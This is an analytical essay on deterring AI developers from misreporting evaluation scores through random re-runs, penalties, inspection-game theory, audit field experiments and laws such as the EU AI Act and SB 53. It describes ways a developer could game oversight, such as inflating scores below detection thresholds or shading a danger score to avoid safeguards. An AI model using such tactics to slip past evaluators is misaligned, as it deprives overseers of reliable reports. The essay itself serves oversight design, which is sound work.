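NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, tried a lighter approach in 2019. It encouraged authors to submit code, introduced a checklist of details to report, and invited volunteers to reproduce accepted papers. The checklist became a regular part of submission and later expanded to other subjects, such as ethics, while the volunteer challenge continued as a separate event. NeurIPS never required a successful reproduction for publication, so the programme did more to increase disclosure than to verify results.

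### Checking every paper or a sample

The AEA checks every paper in its main journals, which it can afford because a typical check costs little. Colliard and colleagues estimate that a check takes about 10 hours, and that checking every paper in ten leading economics journals would cost around $365 per paper. Access to a new dataset costs about $5,600 on average, but several papers can share it. Pérignon later estimated the cost for 12 journals at $763 per paper if each journal has its own team and $330 if they share one. He and Hurlin founded cascad, so they have an interest in these estimates.

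At $365 each, 400 papers a year would cost $146,000. Checking a random 15% would cost about $22,000, or somewhat more because the computers and datasets cost the same however few papers use them. Colliard and colleagues' model of a journal's readers shows what that saving would give up. In the model, the share of papers that mislead readers is:

(1 − π) × (1 − p) × (1 − ρ)

Suppose 10% of the papers submitted to a journal are wrong, re-running a paper's code catches half of the wrong ones it is applied to, and later replications expose a fifth of the wrong papers that are published. With no checks, 8% of papers would mislead readers. Checking every paper would cut that to 4%, but checking 15% of them would only cut it to 7.4%.

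Checking a sample of papers does little to protect readers unless the chance of a check makes authors more careful, but it can show how common errors are. Journals have a good reason to check every paper, because a reader usually relies on one particular paper and its authors can correct it before it is published.

The same argument applies to AI results that are cheap to repeat, such as automatically scored question sets, but not to an agent test that costs $20,000 or a trial with human novices. For those, the checker can follow *Management Science* by examining every package for completeness and fully re-running only a sample.

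Few journals verify results, and cost is only part of the reason. Fišar and colleagues found that 17 of the top 25 economics journals in a 2022 ranking required authors to share data and code, but only six had an editor for them. Colliard and colleagues blame competition. An author can submit a paper to only one journal at a time, while a reader can subscribe to several, so journals compete harder for authors than for readers and may attract them by asking for less. *The Economics of Computational Reproducibility*, a later version of that work by Hurlin, Colliard and Pérignon, adds that reproducibility is a public good with benefits outside academia, so journals have little reason to pay for it.

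Companies that check AI evaluations could face the same pressure if developers choose and pay them, because a checker that demands complete packages may lose the contract to one that doesn't. For journals, Colliard and colleagues suggest that scientific associations, public funders or journals with enough market power impose a common standard. In AI, a regulator could impose one by setting the minimum contents of a package, whichever checker the developer hires.

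## How often to re-run in order to deter misreporting

Re-running a sample leaves most results unchecked, but the prospect of a re-run can make a developer report all of them more carefully. The size of this effect depends on how likely misreporting is to be exposed and how much exposure would harm the developer.

### When misreporting stops paying

Suppose a developer gains an amount g by misreporting one result. The gain might be sales from a higher benchmark score, or the cost of safeguards that a lower danger score lets it skip. The checker re-runs the result with probability p, and the re-run flags the misreport with probability d, its detection power. If it does, the developer loses g and pays a penalty F, which covers fines, lost contracts and damage to its reputation. The developer's expected profit from misreporting is:

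(1 − pd) × g − pd × F

Misreporting doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which is the same as:

p × d × (F + g) ≥ g

With a detection power of 0.7, the required chance of a re-run depends on the penalty as follows.

| Penalty | Chance of a re-run needed to deter |
| --- | --- |
| Five times the gain | 24% |
| Equal to the gain | 71% |
| 0.4 times the gain | 102%, so no frequency is enough |

Even if a result is certain to be re-run, the threat of a penalty deters misreporting only if the penalty is at least 0.43 times the gain, because a re-run has a three in ten chance of missing the misreport.

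The formula assumes that a developer loses its gain when a misreport is exposed, but a developer that has already raised money on a false score may keep it. The condition for deterrence then becomes p × d × F ≥ g. A penalty of five times the gain requires a 29% chance of a re-run, and a penalty equal to the gain can't deter misreporting even if every result is re-run. Exposing a misreport before the model's release therefore deters more than exposing it a year later.

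*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives almost the same condition for AI systems that must justify their proposed actions to an auditor. Its condition also includes the difference in cost between producing a misleading report and an honest one. A misleading report can cost a developer more or less than an honest one. Forging thousands of transcripts takes work, but inventing a score for an agent test saves the $20,000 it would have cost to run.

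### The condition applied to 80 results

Suppose the developer misreports four of its 80 results and the checker re-runs 12 at random. The chance of drawing at least one of the four is 49%, but a re-run may fail to expose a misreported result, so the chance of exposing at least one is about 36%. If the developer loses its gain from all four when one is exposed, a further penalty of at least 1.8 times that total gain is needed to deter misreporting.

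A developer with a single misreport has only a 10.5% chance of exposure, so the penalty must be 8.5 times the gain to deter it. For four equally profitable misreports, the penalty must be 1.8 times their total gain, which is about seven times the gain from one. A penalty large enough to deter one misreport will therefore also deter four.

Repeated checks are more likely to catch a developer that keeps misreporting. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects eight of a company's 20 data controls each year and detects a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a particular fault is 32% in one year and 69% over three years. By the same calculation, re-running 12 of 80 results per model with a detection power of 0.7 gives a 10.5% chance of catching a particular misreported result for one model and 28% over three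 models.

Deterring more valuable misreports takes more frequent re-runs. If the penalty is $10 million, the chance of re-running a result must be 13% to deter a misreport worth $1 million, and 48% to deter one worth $5 million. A high average rate does not make up for re-running the most valuable results too rarely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a rational violator cheats where it is least likely to be caught, so the weakest check roughly sets the detection rate of the whole system.

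A checker responsible for several developers also has to decide how to divide its effort. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* finds that the inspector should concentrate on one party, chosen at random, if each extra unit of effort adds more detection than the last, and spread its effort across the parties if each unit adds less. Agent tests often fit the first case, since a checker with a half-built harness can't detect anything. Question sets usually fit the second, because the first few runs are the most informative.

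### Overstating by less than the test can detect

So far we have fixed the detection power at 0.7, but a developer can lower it by inflating its results less. The table uses the earlier test of 198 science questions, with four runs on each side and a 5% significance level for detecting overstatement.

| Overstatement | Chance that a re-run flags it | Penalty needed if a re-run is certain | Penalty needed if a re-run is 50% likely |
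| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 17% | 4.8 times the gain | 10.5 times |
| 2 points | 41% | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| 3 points | 68% | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 4 points | 88% | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 5 points | 97% | Under 0.1 | 1.1 |

Suppose each point is worth $1 million and the developer knows that the checker will re-run the test. A penalty of $3 million would deter the developer from adding two or more points, but adding one would still be profitable. Re-runs are therefore much better at limiting the size of misreports than at preventing them. A tolerance weakens deterrence further. If the checker calls scores inconsistent only when the evidence shows a gap of more than three points, it will flag an overstatement of exactly three points just 5% of the time.

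A developer that adds one point to every score is more likely to be caught than the table suggests. If the checker averages the differences between reported and re-run scores across 12 similar tests, and the random errors in each are independent, the probability of detecting the inflation rises from 17% to 79%. Averaging doesn't help when the developer has changed a single score, such as from 51% to 49% to stay below a danger threshold.

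### The inspection game

In the deterrence condition, the checker's re-run rate is fixed. A checker may instead re-run less when developers seem honest and more when they don't. Game theorists call this kind of contest an inspection game. Dresher studied it for the American research institute RAND in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962). *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses, including accounting and environmental monitoring.

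The table below adapts the payoffs in Ishikawa and Fontanari's *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) to allow for re-runs that fail to detect a misreport. A re-run costs the checker c, and the checker gains r if it exposes a misreport. Each cell gives the developer's expected payoff, then the checker's.

| | Checker re-runs | Checker doesn't re-run |
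| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer misreports | (1 − d)g − dF; dr − c | g; 0 |
| Developer reports accurately | 0; −c | 0; 0 |

If the penalty for misreporting is large enough and catching it is worth the cost of a re-run, any fixed pair of choices gives either the developer or the checker a reason to switch. If the developer misreports, the checker will want to re-run the evaluation, and the developer will then want to report accurately. But re-running accurate results wastes money, so the checker will want to stop, which gives the developer a reason to misreport again.

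The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each side chooses at random with probabilities that leave the other indifferent:

- chance of a re-run = g / (d × (F + g))
- chance of a misreport = c / (d × r)

The re-run rate is the threshold from the deterrence condition, which is again 24% with a penalty of five times the gain and a detection power of 0.7. If a re-run costs $20,000 and exposing a misreport is worth $1 million to the checker, the developer misreports about 3% of the time.

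Dresher's own game takes place over several periods, with fewer inspections than periods, and the other side can count the inspections. Von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends Dresher's results. When the inspector has only one inspection, the paper's best plan gives every period the same chance of inspection, except that the last gets a higher chance if being caught carries a penalty. Suppose a developer releases four models in a year, the checker can examine only one, and the penalty for being caught misreporting equals the gain from getting away with it. The checker should then give each of the first three models a 20% chance of being examined and the fourth a 40% chance.

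Without saved snapshots of earlier models, a developer could wait for the inspection and misreport afterwards. That strategy succeeds 60% of the time even with the best inspection plan. An arms inspector has to be present when the violation happens, but a checker can go back to an earlier model if the developer has kept the snapshot. Requiring developers to keep snapshots therefore removes most of the advantage of waiting.

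### Whether higher penalties reduce misreporting

The penalty F appears in the formula for the re-run rate but not in the formula for the misreporting rate, so raising it from five to ten times the gain from misreporting cuts the equilibrium re-run rate from 24% to 13%, while developers still misreport 3% of the time. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, made this argument about speeding drivers and the police, and extended it to regulated companies. A higher fine may reduce speeding at first, but the police then patrol less, and drivers go back to speeding as often as before.

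The claim contradicts the economist Gary Becker, who concluded in 1968, as Spengler explains, that the best deterrent combines the largest possible penalty with very little detection effort. Tsebelis replied that this treats the police like the weather, which doesn't depend on whether people carry umbrellas. In Tsebelis's model, a government can reduce offences only by changing the enforcer's payoffs. In the example above, halving the cost of a re-run would halve the rate of misreporting.

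Tsebelis also cited a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. The review only weakly supports his argument, because penalties may deter crime even if the evidence was too limited to confirm it.

Later models have limited the claim that harsher penalties don't reduce offending. In *Does Punishment Matter?*, Pradiptyo (2007) divided the payoffs into finer parts, used empirical studies to reconstruct the game, and found that severity may affect offending. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated finite groups of citizens and inspectors who copy whoever is doing better. Crime was more likely to die out when penalties were either high or barely above the gain from crime, and penalties in between worked worst. When inspectors were extremely rare, the size of the penalty had no effect. The simulation results depend on people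 imitating their peers, which may poorly describe a few large AI companies advised by lawyers.

Recent models of AI oversight show a similar tension. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an auditor checking whether an AI operator has removed people's data from a model, and finds that raising the fine beyond a certain point does not increase compliance further. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the inspection game to training, where one model writes code and another decides whether to challenge it. Heavier penalties make the first model more careful but give the second less reason to check its work. A program that kept adjusting both models' rewards reduced hallucinations on programming tests by as much as 52%. These experiments are only indirect evidence about companies, because they used a small model whose incentives came from training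 rewards.

### Committing to a re-run rate

Tsebelis's result depends on the checker cutting back when misreports become rare. A checker bound by a promise to keep a fixed rate doesn't cut back. In 1966, Michael Maschler analyzed an inspector who announces a random schedule in advance and sticks to it. In von Stengel's account, this inspector inspects exactly as often as one without the commitment, but the other side now obeys the rules for as long as the inspector has inspections left.

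At a re-run rate of 23.8%, honesty and misreporting pay the developer in the example equally well. If the checker commits to a rate of 24%, honesty pays slightly more, so a developer that cares only about money never misreports. Without the commitment, the checker would re-run almost as often and developers would still misreport 3% of the time. Commitment also makes a larger penalty useful, because doubling the penalty to ten times the gain lets the checker commit to a rate of only 13% and still deter every misreport of that size.

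Tsebelis says his result also holds when one side moves first. He argues that if the police patrol more often than the equilibrium rate, the public will stop offending and the police will want to cut back. This argument applies to police who can change their patrol rate later, but Maschler's inspector can't change his inspection rate once he has chosen it.

Keeping a promise to re-run evaluations at a set rate is difficult, because a programme that deters misreporting finds almost none and looks like a waste of money. A law or contract that fixes the number of re-runs for several years would make the promise credible, as would paying for them in advance. The checker should announce the rate but not which evaluations it will re-run, which it can choose later by a public random draw.

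### Varying the rate by report and by record

Economists have also studied which reports to check. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers an investor who can learn a borrower's true income only by paying for an inspection. Under the best contract with non-random inspections, the borrower owes a fixed sum, and the investor inspects only if the borrower claims it can't pay. A borrower gains nothing by overstating its income, so the investor can accept a report of high income without checking.

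When a developer reports a virology score above its danger threshold and accepts the safeguards that follow, the checker can usually leave the result alone, just as a lender has no need to audit a borrower who pays in full. The checker can save its budget for danger scores low enough to avoid safeguards and capability scores high enough to support an advertised lead over a rival. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies a more flexible version of this approach, in which the auditor sets a separate probability of checking each possible report. The checker could, for example, re-run 70% of evaluations with scores just below a danger threshold and 10% of those with ordinary benchmark scores.

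The re-run rate can also depend on the developer's record. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) includes an auditor who plans to check rounds four and eight of 12, but checks every later round after finding a gap above a threshold. Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, showed how a regulator limited to small fines can use this approach by moving offenders into a group that it inspects more often, which they can leave only after complying for a while.

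The threat of having more results re-run after a misreport deters the first misreport only if the extra checks would hurt the developer. They do little harm to a company that plans to be honest from then on, apart from taking staff time and causing delay. But a company that plans to keep misreporting would also lose what it expected to gain from later misreports. The threat is therefore better at stopping habitual misreporting than at preventing an isolated lie about an important model.

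### Field experiments on audits

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there with 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy.

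Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the plants also reduced their pollution. The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much the repeated readings would have achieved if plants had still paid their auditors. For AI evaluations, who pays the checker may matter as much as how often someone re-runs a test.

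In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Villages normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, officials told a random group of villages that an audit was certain. Engineers later dug samples from the roads and estimated what the roads should have cost. About 28% of spending was unaccounted for in villages with the usual audit risk, and the share was eight percentage points lower in villages that expected an audit.

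Most of the losses therefore continued even when an audit was certain. That fits the deterrence condition if detection power or the penalty is low, and Olken notes that auditors mostly found procedural faults, which seldom lead to prosecution. Village officials facing audits also gave more of the paid work to their relatives. A developer that knows its benchmark scores will be re-run might likewise shift its misreporting to claims that a re-run doesn't test.

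*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with Denmark's tax authority on a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half and none of the rest. The next year, it sent some of the taxpayers letters warning of a 50% or a 100% chance of an audit. Both the earlier audits and the letters raised self-reported income, and the 100% letters raised it more than the 50% letters.

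Neither had a noticeable effect on income that employers and banks had already reported to the authority, because people evaded tax on only about 0.3% of it, compared with roughly 40% of the income that only they reported. A public benchmark on a model that anyone can use is like income reported by an employer, since outsiders can compare the developer's claim with their own figures. The threat of a re-run should make more difference for a private test on an unreleased model, which is closer to self-reported income.

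### What a misreport costs an AI developer now

All three experiments took place under governments with established powers to punish. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that no mechanism existed to confirm AI companies' safety claims with confidence, which corresponds to a detection probability close to zero in the formula. Several laws now set a penalty, though none refers specifically to a score that a re-run fails to reproduce.

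| Law | False statements it covers | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information supplied when the European Commission asks for it | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about following the developer's own safety framework | $1 million per violation |
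| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | False statements by large developers on matters the act covers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to document their evaluation results and provide them on request. A developer could therefore be fined for a false score in those documents, but might not be fined for one in a blog post unless it repeated the score to the Commission. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, so it could re-run the developer's test.

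Under California's SB 53, a false virology score could count as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. An inflated mathematics score almost certainly wouldn't, though general laws against deceptive advertising may cover it. SB 53 also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

The maximum penalties differ greatly. Suppose the developer has annual revenue of $20 billion, so that 3% is $600 million, and the authority imposes the maximum. The table shows the largest gain that each penalty would deter at a detection power of 0.7.

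| Penalty | Checker re-runs 12 of 80 at random | Checker is certain to re-run the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | About $117,000 | $2.3 million |
| $600 million | About $70 million | $1.4 billion |

A $1 million fine is therefore too small on its own to deter a misreport that brings forward the release of a major model, even if a re-run is certain. The EU's maximum fine could be large enough, but the Commission would have to prove intent or negligence, and may set a much lower one.

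Loss of reputation is probably the larger penalty for now. The Reflection 70B episode badly damaged the reputations of the people behind it within weeks. But they ran small companies with one prominent claim, and a large developer with popular products could recover from bad press about one benchmark. The checker's findings also can't damage a developer's reputation unless the checker is free to publish them.

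Customers may be able to sue for breach of contract if the developer guaranteed a level of performance. They would still have to show that the false score was part of the deal and caused their loss, and the contract may cap damages. A customer could make a claim easier by writing selected scores into the contract, with a refund if an agreed checker can't reproduce them.

The developer could also put up a deposit and forfeit it for misreporting. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes a testing platform whose participants put up collateral. Reviewers re-run the scoring, and a significant mismatch leads to an investigation. The platform takes collateral from participants who misbehaved and uses it to reward honest contributors. A deposit avoids years of litigation over the fine, but someone still has to decide who is at fault.

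### Honest errors and false alarms

The deterrence condition favours the largest possible penalty, because a larger F lets the checker re-run evaluations less often. But such a penalty would be unfair to developers who make honest mistakes or have bad luck in a re-run. A severe penalty for any mismatch could also lead careful developers to publish fewer results, since they can't be penalised for a score they don't publish.

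One answer is to separate the correction from the punishment. Whatever the cause of an error, the developer corrects the score, gives up any benefit it can return, and pays for the re-run. It pays the full penalty only if there is evidence, such as altered transcripts, of intent or serious carelessness. This weakens deterrence, because such evidence is hard to find. If the authority can prove intent in only one in five of the deliberate misreports that re-runs expose, a penalty of five times the gain has the same expected value as a penalty equal to the gain that is imposed every time. The chance of a re-run needed to deter misreporting then rises from 24% to 71%.

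The developer and the checker both have an interest in avoiding false alarms, the checker because its later findings will carry less weight after a false accusation. *Inspector Leadership*, a book chapter on inspection theory, makes the same point about verification in general and adds that the inspected party obeys the rules in the vast majority of cases.

The checker could require a second mismatch, from new runs by both sides, before anyone imposes a penalty. For 12 accurate results, each tested at the 5% level, this would reduce the chance of wrongly penalising at least one from 46% to 3%. It would also reduce the chance of confirming a real misreport from 70% to 49%. To deter misreporting with a penalty of five times the gain, the checker would therefore have to re-run 27 of the 80 results (34%) instead of 19 (24%).
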